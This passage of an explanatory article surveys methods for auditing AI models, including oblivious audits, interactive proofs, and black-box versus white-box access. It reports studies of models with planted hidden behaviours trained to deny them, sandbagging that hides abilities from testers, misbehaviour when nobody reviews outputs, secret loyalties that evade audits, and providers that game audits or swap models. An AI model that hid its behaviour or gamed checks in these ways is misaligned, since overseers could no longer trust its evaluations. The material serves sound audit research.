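With approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap in such an audit is five points, so a regulator could not have established a one-point disparity in the whole population anyway. Hiding a more serious gap of ten points takes more changes, but still only 20.

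The auditor can include some check questions, whose real answers it already knows because it has asked them through the provider's public service. If the provider changes *m* of the *n* answers, and each of *k* check questions has a probability *q* of escaping the provider's notice, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With five check questions and *q* = 0.8, the chance of catching the provider that changed two answers is only 2%.

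### Questions that the provider cannot single out

The chance of detection rises if the provider has to change more answers. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which questions count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions, for example 2,000.
2. The provider's model answers all of them, and the provider commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
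3. The auditor draws 400 questions at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones.

The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with some margin in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. The table applies their formulas to two equal-sized groups, with five check questions, *q* = 0.8, and a provider that wants a 95% chance of passing.

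| Gap to hide, above the tolerance | Known questions: answers changed | Chance of detection | Hidden questions: answers changed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 of 400 | 2% | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |
| 10 points | 20 of 400 | 18% | 310 of 2,000 | 48% |

The figures for hidden questions are probably too optimistic. The theorem by Godinot and colleagues proves only that this many changes are enough, although they describe them as changes the provider is forced to make. It relies on a conservative inequality, which requires a margin of 21 points and can't be met if the tolerance is smaller. With approval rates near 50%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about seven points. The provider would then need to change only about 84 answers to hide one point and 174 to hide ten, and the chances of detection would be about 16% and 30%. Hiding the questions still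 helps, especially against small manipulations.

Godinot and colleagues simulated providers that concealed half of their disparity, using models trained on three datasets, including credit-card defaults and hate speech. They calculated that hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the questions, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check questions. The cryptography was fast, taking about 0.12 seconds to fetch an answer from a one-gibibyte database. The main extra work is running the provider's model on every candidate question.

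The provider still knows it is being audited, so it could answer all 2,000 questions with a fairer model than the one its customers use. Only the check questions would expose this. For a language model, even these questions would give weaker evidence, because a single mismatch with a known answer may be due to chance. The auditor would have to collect several answers to each check question and run a two-sample test.

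### Checking a few of the provider's own scores

Auditors may also lack the money to grade enough answers, particularly if each one takes an expert's time. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how auditors can leave most of the work to the provider without having to trust it. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true, and the weaker party asks questions that would probably expose a false claim.

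Suppose a provider claims that its assistant answers half of the library's hardest questions correctly, and the library wants to detect any error in that claim larger than *g* = 1 percentage point. To estimate the rate that precisely on its own, the library would have to grade roughly 1/*g*² = 10,000 answers. In the simplest protocol, the library draws 10,000 questions and the provider returns a score for each. The library confirms that the average matches the claim, then grades 300 randomly chosen answers itself. If the provider has falsified at least 1% of the scores, the chance that all 300 checks miss the false ones is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

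The library's grading therefore grows as 1/*g*, and the provider's as 1/*g*². Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better. Their own, more elaborate version needs about the same amount of grading but less communication.

The library still has to collect all 10,000 questions, even though it grades only 300 answers. Couteau and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for inputs drawn from the real world, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a program generates the inputs and both sides can rerun it with agreed random numbers, the library also needs only on the order of 1/*g* inputs. But the result then applies to generated questions, and the library wants to know about the questions its staff ask.

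Honest disagreement between graders also limits what the library can check. If the provider's graders and the library's disagree on 1% of answers, the protocol has to allow for it, and the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* minus two points. The library could then no longer check a claim to within one point, and checking one to within five points would take roughly three times as much grading as if the graders always agreed.

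These proofs also assume that the model doesn't change during the process and that both sides can query it. They can catch a provider that misreports its scores, but a provider that gives auditors a different model would pass. The library could guard against this by recording the assistant's answers during ordinary use and only then asking the provider to score them.

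## Does access to a model's internals find more than questioning it?

When AI companies first let outsiders audit their most advanced models, the auditors could mostly only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures and hidden triggers. By the theorem on undetectable backdoors, some of these triggers can't be found by any efficient search. Auditors also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

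With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, examine what the model represents internally, or train it a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box tester can only collect cases in which the answers weren't tailored. A white-box auditor can also train classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. It would be stronger evidence against tailoring if no classifier could do this, although one classifier's failure may only mean that it was poorly trained. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

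Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor has to run the finished model to learn how it behaves. A black-box test also works on any model, however its developer built it, and reveals no trade secrets. They concede that black-box access isn't always enough, since it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

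The two positions are compatible, so the practical disagreement is about how much auditors miss without further access. Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice is too strong, because models can detect tests, and providers can change answers. Researchers have since tested other parts of the dispute by planting behaviours in models and having auditors look for them.

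### An auditing contest with 56 models

For *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, is close to the hospital library's problem. Others include flattering every user and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

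They planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker method that only showed them evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore has four versions.

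The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and hold conversations in all 13 configurations, and 12 of them gave it one additional tool. The auditor ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
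|---|---|
| None (plain questioning) | 35.5% |
| Fixing the start of an answer, generating the user's next message, or continuing raw text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Fixing the start of answers to many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Generating user messages in many varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Continuing many varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Steering the internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

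Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools. The best two were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe internal activity in words, and another form of steering. Each beat plain questioning on eight of the 14 behaviours. Tools that listed interpretable features of the activity, or the words predicted from a middle layer, helped little overall. None of the five did as well as the three black-box tools that used many varied prompts.

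The effect of the white-box tools depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

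A model trained on documents describing its own behaviour may repeat those descriptions when continuing a similar text. The raw-text tool with many prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on such models after the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% after the stronger. Since its overall average was 58.0%, these figures imply a success rate of about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. On the hardest models to audit, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain questioning, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which kind of model best resembles a future one with a real hidden fault.

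One group of models criticised proposed AI regulation. In one version, the agent found this in one run out of 16 with plain questioning, eight with the list of internal features, and 14 with activation oracles. But the agent also used some tools poorly. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the list included features about competitive programming, yet the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. It also neglected black-box tools, and never used the single-prompt version of the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. A more capable auditor might therefore find more with both kinds of access.

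Each tool had 896 runs but only 14 behaviours to find, so differences in success rate of one or two percentage points are probably noise. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment also doesn't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

Some of the "black-box" tools also require more access than a public chat window gives. Chat windows don't let users fix the start of an answer, and neither do some recent commercial APIs. Generating the user's next message requires inserting the marker that opens a user's turn, and continuing raw text requires leaving out the chat format. Plain questioning, the configuration closest to what most APIs offer, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a tool that generates many varied ordinary questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires special access. Petri comes closest, but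 its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

Human auditors have found the task hard too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their internal activity, the team classified only one correctly and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were hiding abilities. Classifiers based on internal activity were more useful than questioning, but harmless quirks planted by the opposing team also triggered them. Once the auditors could train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding it, but sometimes improved the honest models as well.

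### Finding a behaviour without knowing its trigger

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned further training into a test for unwanted behaviour. They reasoned that a model with a hidden behaviour should learn to show it openly after less training than a model without it. The method has four steps:

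1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant openly showing the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Train the model on them briefly, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%.
3. Train another copy on the same examples, updating all the trainable parameters.
4. Score both copies on new prompts, and divide the first score by the second.

A high ratio suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The auditor judges what counts as high by repeating the test with other models, or with behaviours the model probably doesn't have. The fraction of parameters updated matters because updating all of them teaches almost any model the behaviour, and no model learns it if too few are updated.

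Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers, and on five clean counterparts. Ten prompting methods, each with 100 answers per model, did not distinguish the two groups. After training that updated 5% of the parameters, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its counterpart did, although the training examples never included the trigger.

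The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. These were smaller versions of the hardest kind, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confession. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which nobody had planted anything. Its answers sometimes include claims that it ran code when it had no means of doing so. With 5% of the parameters updated, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. A large automated search for prompts had found neither of the last two behaviours in the model.

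The library could use this approach only if it already suspected that its assistant invents references in some unknown situation, since the method needs examples of the behaviour. A positive result would be evidence of the tendency, but would not show what triggers it or how often staff will encounter it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. In one comparison, even the model that secretly left tasks unfinished struggled to learn to do so openly.

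Fine-tuning offers a level of access between questioning a model and inspecting its internals. Some companies let customers train a model through an API and question the result without seeing the weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could modify these services to let auditors train only a fraction of the parameters, but their own experiments required access to the weights.

### Safety claims that prompts cannot test

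Auditors may also want to check a developer's claims about a model. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues examined selected sections of the system cards (safety reports that companies publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias, and judged that prompts could provide evidence for or against 29 of them: 20 of the 31 about Claude, but only 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

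Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned behaviour that outsiders can't observe or evaluations that they can't repeat. Six described one component, such as a filter or a system prompt, in isolation. For the last three, no prompt could produce an answer that would clearly confirm or contradict the claim. Access to the model's weights would not settle all of these claims. An auditor would still need the records to check a company's account of its own evaluation, and access to a filter to test it.

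Even the testable claims often go untested. Moshood and colleagues selected 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but these were relevant to only 17 of the 29 testable claims. They then sent both models 1,836 reworded prompts. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In many of the others, the rewording had changed the intent of the request or the model had not really complied.

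The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. At least one of these contradictions is debatable, because the claim came from a discussion of a multiple-choice test of social bias, and the evidence against it was a reply that listed slurs.

Training records can reveal things that are hard to find by questioning a model or inspecting its weights. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model secretly favoured, but a check of the training data found planted examples.

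### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A single internal recording can distinguish two networks that give identical answers, if the tester already knows both designs. An auditor who examines a real model's internals has to work out the design, and more than one design may fit the evidence.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The network was small enough for them to check a huge number of possible explanations, using two common strategies.

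The first strategy looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets the neurons in it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher changes the activity of those neurons and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm.

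As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not generally leave only one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough for practical purposes if it correctly predicts what a model will do and helps a developer change it, even if other explanations fit equally well. But the other explanations matter when the claim is about the mechanism itself, such as that the library's assistant invents references because it assembles titles from familiar parts. Passing the usual internal checks would not rule out a different mechanism. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, and large language models may have fewer competing explanations, or stricter tests may exclude most of them. They argue that anyone who expects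 the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

### Matching the access to the question

The evidence since 2024 supports Casper and colleagues' view that questioning misses a lot, but white-box tools have not proved generally better at finding hidden behaviours. The kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question about the library's assistant | Access needed |
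|---|---|
| How often will staff get an invented reference? | Black-box access and a representative sample of their questions |
| Might it have a particular tendency that ordinary tests don't reveal? | Fine-tuning, with other models or behaviours for comparison |
| Does the model or a filter prevent a known failure? | Separate access to each component |
| Did the developer run the tests it reports, and what was in the training data? | The developer's records |
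| Is a proposed explanation of its errors wrong? | White-box access, including the ability to change internal activity |

Whatever access auditors have to a model, they can still miss a behaviour they did not suspect, and an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that would.

Cen and Alur apply similar reasoning to a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The law concerns how often the software selects people from different groups, so an auditor with realistic applications may need only black-box access. They also point out that a company benefits from revealing as little as possible if the auditor has to prove that its system breaks a rule, but has a reason to provide more evidence if it has to prove that the system complies.

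Developers can also grant deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools on the developer's servers, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
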